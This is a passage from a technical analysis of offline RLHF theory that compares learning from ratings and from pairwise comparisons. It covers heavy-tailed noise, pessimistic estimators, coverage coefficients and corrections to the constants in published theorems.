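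LCB itself can do worse at low rewards, because its penalty reflects the noise at the top of the scale. If two lower estimates are both negative, step 4 turns them into a tie. This flaw comes from the algorithm rather than the ratings. Corollary 3's upper bound still holds, but it may be loose.

The rate is truly slow only if the steepness limit is dropped, one of the two actions lies where h̄ is flat, and the noise does not vanish there. The r² + ε case meets all three conditions, but the paper does not show that human ratings do.

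### Flat parts of the scale

Even where the slow rate holds, it matters only if the best available action lies on a flat part of h̄. The function r² is flat at the bottom, so bad replies with different rewards get similar average ratings. In the wine example, r² helps because replies A and B differ by 0.2 in reward but by 0.28 in average rating. If the noise is the same as before, the learner needs only about half as many ratings to tell them apart.

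A flat top does more damage. Suppose raters give nearly full marks to any reply without an obvious fault, so that

h̄(r) = 1 − (1 − r)².

A perfect reply then averages 1, and a reply with a true reward of 0.9 averages 0.99. The earlier calculation applies with the scale reversed, so with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 ratings, gaps of up to about 0.1 between the best replies are too small to detect. Developers are more likely to face this bias as an assistant improves, because more of the replies they want to compare are good.

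The formula in Theorem 2 doesn't capture this loss because it depends only on the slope near zero, where this function is steep. For this function, h̄⁻¹(0.01) is about 0.005, while the hidden gap is about 0.1. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem in Theorem 3 with the flatness limit, which excludes functions with a flat top. A more general measure would be the largest reward gap, anywhere on the scale, that produces a rating gap too small to see.

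Rating scales with only a few grades also create flat parts. If a rater rounds to the nearest of five grades, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, two replies with rewards of 0.80 and 0.84 both round to 0.75. If the rater's impression has an error with standard deviation 0.05 before rounding, the replies get the top grade 7% and 24% of the time, and their average ratings are about 0.77 and 0.81. The averages differ only because of this error. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the better reply would get the top grade about once in 4,300 ratings and the other practically never. With no error, both replies would always get the same grade, and h̄ would no longer be strictly increasing.

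*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies this problem for users who place the boundaries between grades at different points, which the learner doesn't know. These differences help because two items that get the same grade from one user may get different grades from another. But the learner needs many queries to find a user whose boundary separates the two items. The paper concludes that producing a fine ranking takes far fewer comparisons than discrete ratings, even when nobody makes mistakes. It also notes that some earlier results in favour of ratings assumed a continuous scale.

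### When pessimism fails

Theorem 1 concerns noise instead of bias. It states that when the noise has degree q = 2 or higher, LCB can lose a constant fraction of the reward range however many ratings it has. This happens even with a decent dataset, in which half the ratings are of the best action.

In the earlier examples of pessimism, the penalty stopped the learner from choosing rarely tried actions that looked good by luck, but in Theorem 1 the learner chooses the lucky action despite the penalty.

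The proof uses a single context with n² actions, where n is the number of ratings. One action is the best, and the others all have the same lower reward. In the version for the running example, the best action has a reward of 3/4 and the others have 1/2, so a wrong choice lowers the reward by 1/4. On average, half the ratings go to the best action and half are spread evenly over the others. With 1,000 ratings, there are a million actions. About 500 of the inferior ones get a single rating each, and the rest get none.

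The learner now has about n/2 lower estimates that each depend on one rating. The penalty on those estimates grows like √(ln n). This is just fast enough for normal noise, because the largest of n/2 normal errors grows at the same rate. But the largest of n/2 errors of the form ε|ε| grows like ln n, so as n grows, one of them eventually exceeds the penalty by enough for its action to beat the best action. For noise of degree q, the largest error grows like (ln n)^(q/2), which is why the penalty in Theorem 3 has (ln(SA/δ))^q under its square root.

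The next table gives the approximate chances of a wrong choice when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average ratings differ by 0.5, δ = 0.05 and c = √2.

| Ratings | Actions | Penalty after one rating | Wrong choice, normal noise | Wrong choice, noise ε\|ε\| |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 5.8 | under 1 in a million | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 6.5 | under 1 in a million | 73% |
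| 100,000 | 10 billion | 7.2 | under 1 in a million | 99.9% |

With the heavier noise, the learner does worse in the rows with more ratings, but only because each row is a different problem, and the number of actions grows with the square of the number of ratings. On any fixed problem, ratings of every action in the dataset accumulate, their averages settle down and LCB eventually finds the best action. Theorem 1 therefore means only that no single sample size is enough for all problems of this kind.

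An instance like this isn't far-fetched for language models, because so many replies are possible. But nobody trains a language model by keeping a separate average for each reply. A reward model predicts ratings from the text, so ratings of one reply also inform its predictions for similar replies, which the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't account for. The construction also isn't evidence in favour of comparisons, because the bound that Ji and colleagues prove for them grows with the number of actions and is vacuous when there are n² actions.

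### Bounded scales

Ji and colleagues conclude that the learner needs to know the shape of the noise distribution, not just its variance, and they consider this unrealistic for human ratings. But Theorem 1 requires unbounded noise, and most rating scales limit the noise because they have a lowest and a highest score.

For ratings between 0 and 1 and a single context, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the penalty

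√(ln(2A/δ)/(2m)).

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded numbers can stray from its mean, whatever their distribution, so the learner needs to know only the width of the rating scale. With a million actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty after one rating is about 2.96, almost three times that width, so even a perfect score gives a lower estimate of about −1.96. An action needs nine ratings before its penalty falls below 1 and its lower estimate can be positive.

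This is enough to make the construction in Theorem 1 fail. Suppose the layout is the same, with half the ratings on the best action and n² actions for n ratings, but the ratings are on a scale from 0 to 1. For 10,000 ratings and 100 million actions, the guarantee that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove limits the loss to about 0.13, with probability at least 90%. For a million ratings and a trillion actions, the limit is about 0.016. These limits apply to the loss in average rating, which is the same as the loss in true reward only if the raters are unbiased.

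However, a penalty based on the width of the scale can overestimate the noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of a rating can't exceed 0.5, and the penalty above matches the one for normally distributed noise with that standard deviation. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, the penalty is five times larger than necessary, and the learner needs 25 times as many ratings to reduce it to the right level. The excess is greater on an open-ended scale where most scores fall between 0 and 10 but someone occasionally enters 1,000.

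In *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem for online learning by replacing the ordinary average with Catoni's estimator, which limits the influence of extreme values. When the learner knows the variance of each reward, its regret depends on the total variance and only logarithmically on the reward range. The paper also proves a lower bound that matches the main term of this regret. When the variance is unknown, a second version of the algorithm has a similar guarantee that also depends on the fourth moment, a measure of how heavy the tails are.

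### Robust averages

An offline learner can also change how it averages ratings. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys estimators that need only a finite variance. The simplest, the *median of means*, splits the ratings of an action into k groups of equal size, averages each group, and takes the median of the k averages. One extreme rating can distort only the average of its own group.

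The proof of its guarantee is short. If each group has m ratings with standard deviation σ, a group's average lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half the groups are, and the chance of that is at most exp(−k/8). With about 8 ln(1/δ) groups and n ratings in total, the error is therefore at most

σ · √(32 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the ordinary average, when only the variance is known, the best general guarantee is about σ/√(nδ). For 10,000 ratings, σ = 1 and a failure probability of one in a million, the first limit is 0.21 and the second is 10. Lugosi and Mendelson also give a lower bound showing that no estimator can improve on the median of means by more than a constant factor.

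This comparison overstates the advantage of the median of means for the noise in Ji and colleagues' model. The average of many such ratings is nearly normal, so it is much more accurate than in the worst case among distributions with finite variance. The problem in Theorem 1 comes entirely from actions with one rating, and the median of means can't produce a reliable estimate from one rating either. With a million actions and an overall failure probability of 0.05, it needs 135 groups, and therefore at least 135 ratings per action.

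However, this requirement suggests a simple rule, which is to give the lowest possible estimate to any action with fewer ratings than the method needs. In the construction with 1,000 ratings, only the best action has enough, so the learner chooses it. The rule uses only the variance of the noise. Theorem 1 therefore applies to penalised plain averages, and a different algorithm with the same knowledge avoids the failure. When data are scarce, however, the rule also makes the learner ignore a good action that people have rated only 100 times.

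*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) combines the median of means with pessimism. The method divides the dataset into several parts and estimates the value of each action separately from each part. It then takes a low quantile of these estimates, such as the value that only a quarter of them fall below, instead of their median. Where data are scarce, the estimates vary more and the low quantile drops, so the method is pessimistic without a formula for the penalty. The theory doesn't require the noise to have a finite variance.

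Zhu and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards in standard offline datasets of simulated control tasks. Adding the robust step to the same learning algorithm raised returns by 30% on one dataset of a running robot and by 200% on a kitchen task. Splitting the data and averaging the estimates, instead of taking the median, did not help. Because the noise was artificial, the results show that the method can handle extreme errors, but they don't show whether human raters make such errors. Dividing the data also helps little when most actions have only one rating, because only one part of the data can then contain a rating of each such action.

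None of these methods corrects bias. A robust average estimates h̄(r) more reliably, but if the raters give nearly the same average score to good and excellent replies, the learner still needs very many ratings to tell them apart.

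## What can be guaranteed when learning from comparisons

Ji and colleagues contrast their results for ratings with a guarantee for comparisons, adapted from a theorem in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023). The guarantee is for *pessimistic maximum likelihood*, a method that applies pessimism to comparisons, where the learner has no average score from which to subtract a penalty.

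### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a reward function f̂ to the comparisons, by finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Draw a confidence set around the fit. The set contains every reward function f for which the average of ([f(s, a) − f(s, a′)] − [f̂(s, a) − f̂(s, a′)])² over the comparisons in the dataset is at most b².
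3. For each policy, find the reward function in the set that gives it the lowest expected reward. Choose the policy whose worst case is best.

In the wine example, suppose raters compare A with B 1,000 times and A wins 550. They also compare C with B once, and C wins. Rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1, so no fitted gap can exceed 1. The fit gives A a lead over B of ln(550/450), or about 0.20. C's single win is most probable when its lead over B is as large as possible, so the fit sets that lead to 1. A learner that picks the response with the highest fitted reward therefore sends C, which recommends hot water. Under the true rewards, C beats B in 38% of comparisons, so this learner would send C in 38% of datasets, however often raters compared A with B.

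Now let g_A and g_C be the leads of A and C over B, and let the confidence set be

1,000 · (g_A − 0.2)² + (g_C − 1)² ≤ 16

which allows about two standard errors for A. Within this set, A's lead can be as low as 0.07. C's lead can be anything down to −1, the lowest value that the range of rewards permits. B's lead over itself is 0, so the learner chooses A.

The example measures every reply relative to B because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) generalize this by subtracting the expected reward of a reference policy before taking the worst case. They recommend a reference policy that selects items the same way the dataset's creators selected one of the two items for each comparison.

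### The linear guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assume that the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a known list of d numerical features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. For a language model, the features could be the output of the network just before its last layer. No feature vector is longer than L, and θ is no longer than B. Leaving out a small correction for directions that the data don't cover, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

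SubOpt ≤ constant · coverage · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

The coverage factor measures how far the best policy's average features lie from a reference vector v, giving more weight to distance in directions where the compared replies hardly differ. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the model allows, so 1/γ is the curvature constant κ. The theorem gives γ as 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), but the proof uses 2LB instead of LB, because the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either.

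Apart from these factors, the loss shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on d, n and coverage. This bound uses weight vectors of length at most 1, so it doesn't show that the factor 1/γ is unavoidable.

They also construct a problem on which plain maximum likelihood fails and the pessimistic version succeeds. It has four actions with rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. Raters compare the first two actions n − 1 times and the second with the third once. The second action wins that comparison with probability 27%. When it does, plain maximum likelihood usually picks one of the two worst actions and loses at least 1, so its expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n. The best action never appears in the data, but its features differ from the third action's in the same way the first action's differ from the second's. The many comparisons of the first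 two actions therefore show that the best action beats the third, and the pessimistic learner can use this.

As in the wine example, all the additional data go to one pair, while the decisive comparison happens only once. If every relevant pair keeps a fixed share of the dataset, plain maximum likelihood can do very well. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses offline data drawn from the starting policy. It shows that, for a fixed class of possible rewards, the expected loss of a learner without pessimism falls exponentially in n. The case for pessimism therefore depends on datasets in which some pairs stay rare.

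### Rankings and nonlinear rewards

The theory extends to raters who rank K replies instead of choosing between two. A developer can fit the whole ranking or split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that both approaches recover θ, and that fitting the whole ranking is more precise in large samples.

For nonlinear rewards, the bound that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove contains an error term that doesn't vanish as n grows. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by using the likelihood directly to define the confidence set, which contains every reward function that fits the observed choices almost as well as the best one. Their guarantee covers general classes of reward functions, including neural networks, as long as the class contains the true reward. But finding the policy that does best under the worst reward in the set is computationally hard in general.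 *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VPO, a less computationally demanding method that adds a penalty to the training objective instead of constructing a confidence set. With linear rewards and good coverage, its loss also shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

If the true reward lies outside the assumed class, more data may not help. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* studies this problem for linear rewards, when training also penalises departures from a reference policy. Its bound for learning a reward and then a policy gains a constant term for the misfit. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and the paper's bound for this method can still shrink if the developer adjusts the strength of the penalty.

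### Theorem 4

Ji and colleagues apply the linear theorem to a table with one unknown reward for each context-action pair. The number of features is then SA, the number of contexts times the number of actions. With rewards between 0 and R, their Theorem 4 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality is at most

constant · C† · R · [ √((SA + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)) + √(S²A² ln(n/δ) / n) ]

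where γ = 1/(2 + exp(R√(SA)) + exp(−R√(SA))). The coverage coefficient C† is defined by

C†² = the largest value of [average of v(s, π⋆(s))]² / average of [v(s, a) − v(s, a′)]²

The average in the numerator is over messages, and the one in the denominator is over the pairs that raters compare. The maximum is over all tables v whose entries add up to zero.

The table v can be read as a possible error in the fitted rewards. The numerator is the effect of this error on the estimated value of the best policy, and the denominator measures how much the error changes the compared reward differences. If some error changes the estimated value of the best policy without changing any of these differences, C† is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

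### Which pairs the data must contain

The next table gives the coverage coefficient for the wine message, where A is the best reply. The middle column uses the definition in Theorem 4, which measures A against the average of all three replies. The last column measures A against B. With a single message, the comparisons form a graph in which each reply is a point and each compared pair is a line. The value in the last column is the square root of the effective resistance between A and B when each line's conductance is its share of the comparisons.

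| Comparisons in the dataset | A against the average | A against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A third each of A–B, B–C and A–C | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Half A–B, half B–C | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 99% A–B, 1% B–C | 3.40 | 1.01 |
| All A–B | infinite | 1.00 |
| All B–C | infinite | infinite |

If raters compare only B with C, A could have any reward, so no method can tell that it is the best reply. If they compare only A with B, the coefficient is infinite when A's value is measured against the average, because the average depends on C's unknown reward. But the comparisons do show A's value relative to B, so with B as the reference, a pessimistic learner correctly sends A. If C were the best reply, this learner would still send A or B. To have a guarantee whichever reply is best, the developer needs comparisons that link every reply to the others, directly or through a chain.

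The choice of reference affects how many comparisons are needed, even when the graph is connected. That number grows with the square of the coefficient, so in the third row, measuring against the average requires about 11 times as many comparisons as measuring against B. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

Ratings don't need such links. Suppose there is a fourth reply, D, and raters compare only A with B and C with D. Every reply appears in half of the comparisons, but the data don't show whether A is better than C. If the same raters had scored the four replies equally often, the learner could have ranked all of them. The contrast is sharper when the data come from the best policy, because ratings of the best reply are ideal for a pessimistic learner, while comparing that reply with itself reveals nothing. Zhan and colleagues prove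 lower bounds showing that offline learning from preferences needs a different kind of coverage from learning with direct rewards. To their knowledge, theirs was the first theoretical separation between the two.

### Offsets between messages

Theorem 4 has a flaw when there is more than one message. Suppose 75% of users ask about the wine stain and 25% ask who the South African president is, with three possible replies to each question. Let v be 1 for every reply about wine and −1 for every reply about the president. The six entries sum to zero, as the definition requires. Raters only compare replies to the same message, so every compared difference is 0, which makes the denominator 0. The numerator is (0.75 − 0.25)² = 0.25. C† is therefore infinite, however many times raters compare every pair of replies.

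The same happens with any number of contexts unless all are equally likely, in which case the offsets cancel in the numerator. Comparisons leave one constant undetermined in every context. Requiring all entries to add up to zero removes only one of these constants, which is enough for a single context but not for several. So for almost any realistic mix of messages, the published theorem gives no guarantee.

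The fault is in the coefficient more than in the algorithm, because these offsets don't affect the choice among replies to the same message.

We can fix this by centring the rewards, which means subtracting from each reward the average for all replies to the same message. The wine rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. Adding 10 to all the original rewards would not change the centred ones. Centring also leaves the suboptimality unchanged. The proof of Theorem 4 then works as before, with the maximum taken only over tables v whose entries add up to zero within every message. The new coefficient is finite whenever the comparisons for each message link all of its replies. If each message is as common in the dataset as in use, the square of the new coefficient is the average of the squared single-message coefficients. The middle column of the table lists the single-message coefficients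 before squaring.

Several papers include a version of this step. The reference vector v of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao achieves it if v is the average feature vector of one reference reply per message, but Ji and colleagues leave v out of their version. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, centre rewards on the average under the policy that produced the data. They show that a small error in the centred rewards guarantees a small loss, both for a pessimistic learner and for one that picks the action with the highest estimate. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) points out that the unknown offsets still affect a requirement that a policy reach an absolute level of welfare, but not a requirement that it beat a baseline by some margin.

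A learner can also centre ratings by subtracting one from another, so this advantage isn't unique to comparisons. Lee and colleagues study numerical scores that include an arbitrary shift in each context, such as when raters score everything lower on difficult questions. Fitting differences between scores removes the shift, but with linear rewards it can also increase the variance, so neither fitting scores nor fitting differences is always better.

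### The exponential constant

Even with the repaired coefficient, the bound is far too large to use. For R = 1 and SA = 100 (for example, 20 kinds of message with five possible replies each), exp(R√(SA)) is exp(10), about 22,000. The error bound is multiplied by this factor, so the number of comparisons needed is multiplied by its square. With the unspecified constant and the coverage coefficient both set to 1, and δ = 0.05, the part of the bound that contains γ falls below 0.1 only after about 5 trillion comparisons.

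The number is large because the linear theorem limits the length of the weight vector θ, while the table version limits the size of each entry. With SA entries of size at most R, the length can reach R√(SA), which is 10 here. The theorem therefore allows for reward differences of about 10 between two replies, although no true difference can exceed 1.

The conversion is unnecessary, because the algorithm already keeps every fitted reward between −R and R, so no fitted difference exceeds 2R. Using this directly replaces 1/γ by

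2 + exp(2R) + exp(−2R)

which is about 9.5 for R = 1, whatever the number of contexts and actions. The 5 trillion comparisons become about 930,000. If the learner also requires that rewards for the same message differ by at most R, the factor falls to 5.1. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has an offline bound of this kind, in which the curvature constant depends only on the range of rewards.

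The other term in Theorem 4's bound, with S²A² under the root, is then larger and requires about 20 million comparisons. It arises because Ji and colleagues define coverage by the probability of drawing each pair. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound has no such term because they define coverage by the pairs in the dataset.

A bound that grows exponentially with R is still a problem when some replies are much better than others. If one reply beats another 99% of the time, their rewards differ by about 4.6, and the slope of the logistic function there is about 1/101, so a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the reward. A reply that wins 99.5% of the time instead of 99% has a reward about 0.7 higher, while the same half-point change near 50% changes the reward by only 0.02. A lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* limits the error in the predicted probabilities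 without a factor exponential in R, and that factor appears only when a proof converts probabilities into rewards.

An offline learner does need some of these extra comparisons. Suppose two good replies each beat a poor one about 99% of the time, and raters never compared the good ones with each other. The learner has to infer the gap between the good replies from the few times the poor one wins, so it needs about 25 times as many comparisons for a given precision as it would if the outcomes were close to even. The bound overstates this increase as about 640-fold, because it contains 1/γ² where the variance of a large-sample estimate contains only 1/γ.

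An online learner can avoid most of the problem by asking raters to compare the two good replies directly. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gave the first online algorithm without exponential dependence on the reward range, which earlier researchers had conjectured was unavoidable. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proved regret bounds that are polynomial in the reward range for problems with a single context.

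### Ratings and comparisons on the same problem

Ji and colleagues present Theorem 4 as a clear contrast to Theorem 1, in which heavy-tailed noise makes the rating learner fail on a problem with n² actions. But the comparison bound gives no guarantee on that problem. With 1,000 comparisons and a million actions, the S²A² part alone is about 100,000, while the loss can't exceed 1. The bound stays that large even with good coverage, where every comparison includes the best action and C† is about 1.

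The comparison algorithm also fails on that problem. The confidence set in Theorem 4 has a radius that grows with √(SA/n). With 1,000 comparisons of a million actions, the set contains every possible reward function, unless the unspecified constant in the radius is tiny. Every action then has the same worst case, −R, so the learner has no basis for choosing the best one. The two theorems therefore don't show comparisons succeeding on a problem where ratings fail.

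A smaller problem does produce such a contrast. Suppose a dataset has a million judgements covering the best reply, one common rival and 1,000 rare replies that each appear about once. The noise in the ratings has the form ε|ε| and a standard deviation of 1, and the best reply's average rating is 0.5 higher than the others'. With the same penalty as in the earlier table for Theorem 1, about half the time LCB picks a rare reply that happened to be rated highly. If the number of rare replies grows like √n, this probability approaches 1 as n increases.

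Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the best reply and the common rival. If the learner uses the rival as its reference and a constant based on the range of rewards, the linear bound shrinks like √(A/n), which here is about n^(−1/4), so the pessimistic learner eventually finds the best reply. The difference between comparisons and ratings comes from the noise, since a comparison has only two possible outcomes, while a rating on an open-ended scale can be wrong by any amount. A bounded rating scale, or a rule that ignores rarely rated replies, would remove this difference.

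Ji and colleagues also compare the 1/√n rate in Theorem 4 with the slower n^(−1/4) rate for ratings with the bias r². Their conditions rule out the slower rate, but it occurs in the earlier example with ratings of the form r² + ε. With σ = 0.5, true rewards of 0 and 0.07, and 10,000 ratings, the learner picks the worse reply 31% of the time, so its expected loss is about 0.022, as found in that example. With 10,000 Bradley–Terry comparisons, it picks the worse reply about once in 4,300 tries, and its expected loss is below 0.00002.

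Comparisons do much better than ratings on this problem, and no better use of the ratings would change that. But the calculation squares the reward before a rater scores a single reply, and doesn't square it when the same rater compares two.

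## When comparisons carry the same bias as ratings

In that example, comparisons lose their advantage once the rater's bias affects them too. Ji and colleagues describe this case with the *biased Bradley–Terry model*. The rater chooses according to h̄(r), the average rating that an action would get, instead of its true reward r. The chance of preferring a to a′ in context s becomes

Λ(h̄(r(s, a)) − h̄(r(s, a′)))

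With h̄(r) = r² and true rewards of 0 and 0.07, the rater responds to a gap of only 0.0049. After 10,000 comparisons, the learner picks the worse reply about 40% of the time, up from once in 4,300 tries when the rater responded to the full gap of 0.07. Comparisons are slightly worse than ratings here, since a learner given 10,000 ratings with σ = 0.5 picks the worse reply 31% of the time.

The bias can also help. In the wine example, squaring the rewards widens the gap between replies A and B, as it did for ratings, and raises A's chance of winning from 55% to 57%. The flat-topped bias 1 − (1 − r)² narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.12 and lowers A's chance to 53%.

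There is some evidence that people apply the same judgement when they rate responses as when they compare them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to score two responses to a prompt on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much. The stated preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They scored the second as more helpful in 39.3% and the first in 33.9%. If the order of the responses caused part of this preference for the second, it affected both kinds of feedback about equally. But the annotators gave their scores first, so they may have made their preferences consistent with them.

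### Theorem 5

Ji and colleagues analyse the biased model for a single context with two actions, whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1. Half the ratings go to each action, and the rating noise has standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Let n_rate and n_pref be the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorem 5 states that

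n_rate / n_pref < 0.25σ²

Ratings would therefore be the more efficient choice whenever σ² is at most 4, which allows a standard deviation of up to 2, twice the width of the range of average ratings. Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons have no provable advantage when both kinds of feedback are equally biased and uncertain.

A direct calculation, using the earlier standard errors for two replies, gives a different threshold. Let Δ be the gap between the two average ratings. With n ratings, the actions are

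Δ√n/(2σ)

standard errors apart. With n comparisons, the better action wins with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4, so its observed share of wins is about

Δ√n/2

standard errors above one half. The two expressions are equal when n_rate = σ² · n_pref, so the break-even point is σ = 1.

If Δ = 0.2 and the allowed chance of error is 5%, the estimates must be separated by 1.645 standard errors. The learner then needs about 270 comparisons, or about 68 ratings if σ = 0.5 and about 1,080 if σ = 2. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of ratings to comparisons is 0.25, but the theorem implies it should be below 0.0625.

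The bias function cancels out of the ratio because it affects the number of labels only through Δ, which affects the numbers for comparisons and ratings in the same way. Equal bias makes learning harder or easier, but whether comparisons or ratings need fewer labels depends on the noise.

### Where the published constant goes wrong

The proof uses two formulas. With L = ln(1/δ) and p = Λ(Δ), they are

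n_pref = 2L / [p(1 − 1/(2p))²] and n_rate = σ²L/Δ²

As the gap Δ approaches zero, the first approaches 16L/Δ², so the ratio tends to σ²/16. Ji and colleagues give the limit as σ²/4. Correcting only this error would make ratings look even better, because the break-even point would move from σ = 2 to σ = 4.

The rating count is too low by a factor of eight. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form the paper quotes, requires four times as many ratings as the proof uses. The formula also counts the ratings of only one action, although the theorem refers to the total. The comparison count is about twice what Hoeffding's inequality would give, because it comes from a loose tail bound. The table shows the effect of each correction for small gaps.

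| Calculation | Ratings | Comparisons | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formulas in the proof | σ²L/Δ² | 16L/Δ² | σ²/16 |
| Rating count corrected | 8σ²L/Δ² | 16L/Δ² | σ²/2 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for both | 8σ²L/Δ² | 8L/Δ² | σ² |

With the same inequality on both sides, the ratio agrees with the direct calculation.

The errors are large enough to reverse the conclusion. For Δ = 0.2, σ = 2 and δ = 0.05, reducing the chance of choosing the wrong action to 5% takes 1,080 ratings or 270 comparisons, but the published formulas give about 300 ratings and 1,330 comparisons. Even 300 ratings of *each* action leave an 11% chance of choosing the wrong one, while 1,330 comparisons reduce that chance to about 0.01%.

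### The noise hidden in the Bradley–Terry model

Ratings still need fewer labels when their noise is low. How low it must be depends on the noise in the comparisons, which the biased Bradley–Terry model fixes in advance. For small gaps, the model's logistic function behaves like the Thurstone model with a noise level σ_o of about 1.60. The break-even point of σ = 1 is therefore the same threshold as σ_o = 1.60σ_c from the earlier calculation for two replies, expressed in different units.

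This makes it hard to say the theorem compares feedback with equal uncertainty. If the rater compares two replies by privately scoring both, a σ_o of 1.60 corresponds to σ = 1.13, which is above the break-even point. So when bias and noise are both equal, comparisons keep the small advantage per label that they had without bias, but not per reply read.

The fixed noise level is also implausibly high for rewards between 0 and 1, because, as in the unbiased model, no reply can win more than 73% of its comparisons against another. Multiplying the gap inside Λ by a number β allows for more consistent raters. One comparison is then worth β²σ² ratings, and the break-even point moves to σ = 1/β.

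In the wine example without bias, A leads C by 0.7 and wins 67% of the time when β = 1. If 95% of raters would actually choose A, β is about 4.2 and the break-even value of σ is about 0.24. With σ = 0.3, one comparison is then worth about 1.6 ratings, whereas with β = 1 it would be worth only 0.09. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 can't have a σ above 0.5, so with β = 1 a comparison could never be worth more than a quarter of a rating, but that limit reflects the choice of units much more than how people judge.

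### From practical success to low bias

Ji and colleagues draw a conclusion about human raters from their theorem. Their argument has three steps:

1. Comparisons work better than ratings in practice.
2. If both had the same bias and uncertainty, comparisons would have no advantage.
3. It is therefore reasonable to believe that comparisons contain less bias and uncertainty.

For the first step, they cite the success of systems such as InstructGPT. That shows comparisons can work well, but not how well ratings would have worked on the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from the same base model on each kind of annotation. They then measured how often each model preferred the better of two responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 such choices. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 91.5 for plain comparisons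 and 92.7 for comparisons weighted by the strength of the preference.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the format "does not matter too much" as long as training uses all the information in the annotations. Their best model, trained first on scores and then on weighted comparisons, reached 93.7. The test isn't perfectly balanced, because each pair came with two scores but only one preference, and they discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear overall preference. Still, comparisons showed no advantage over ratings in this dataset.

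The second step holds only when the rating noise is below the break-even point. Above that point, comparisons win even if they carry the same bias as ratings, so their success needs no further explanation. Ji and colleagues put the break-even point at σ = 2, which made noise above it seem unlikely. With the point at σ = 1, or at 0.24 for more consistent raters, noise above it is quite possible.

Even if both steps held, the third would not separate bias from noise. Suppose that among the best replies, a small increase in true reward raises the average rating by s times as much, and raises the quantity that people use in comparisons by t times as much. One comparison is then worth

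(βσt/s)²

ratings. If experiments showed that a comparison was worth four ratings, the explanation could be bias, with βσ = 1 and t = 2s. It could equally be noise, with t = s and βσ = 2. The experiments of Shah and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, where direct comparisons usually contained fewer errors than comparisons made from scores, don't settle this either, because a flatter scale and a noisier one both produce more errors.

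The claim that comparisons are "less biased" is also narrow, because the theory doesn't account for any preference for long or confident replies. Comparisons may make this bias worse. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested language models as judges and found that adding assertive or wordy passages to a poorer response often made it win a comparison, while absolute scores penalised low quality more consistently.

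*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) attributes this to comparisons exaggerating small, superficial differences.

Comparisons can be more reliable than ratings and still have a bias of their own. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) used four AI judges to compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, showing each pair in both orders. Pairwise judging was more reliable than scoring single responses, but a response gained 8.6 percentage points on average from appearing first, and up to 25 points for one system. Averaging over both orders addresses this bias, but collecting more comparisons in one order does not. These results come from AI judges, so they show only that less noisy judgments can still be biased.

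### Other reasons comparisons might work better

Speed may instead explain why comparisons beat ratings. If a comparison takes 60% as long as a rating, the break-even point for equal labeling time falls from σ = 1 to about 0.77. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. But *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and proposes using them to find the good items, then comparisons to rank those items.

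Comparisons may also be easier to explain. A developer who asks for scores has to define what each grade means, and Goldberger and Rudi point out that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports an eight-person study in which participants used different numbers of grades and spread their ratings over them very differently. People who are asked which of two replies is better don't need to agree on a scale, but they must still agree on what "better" means.

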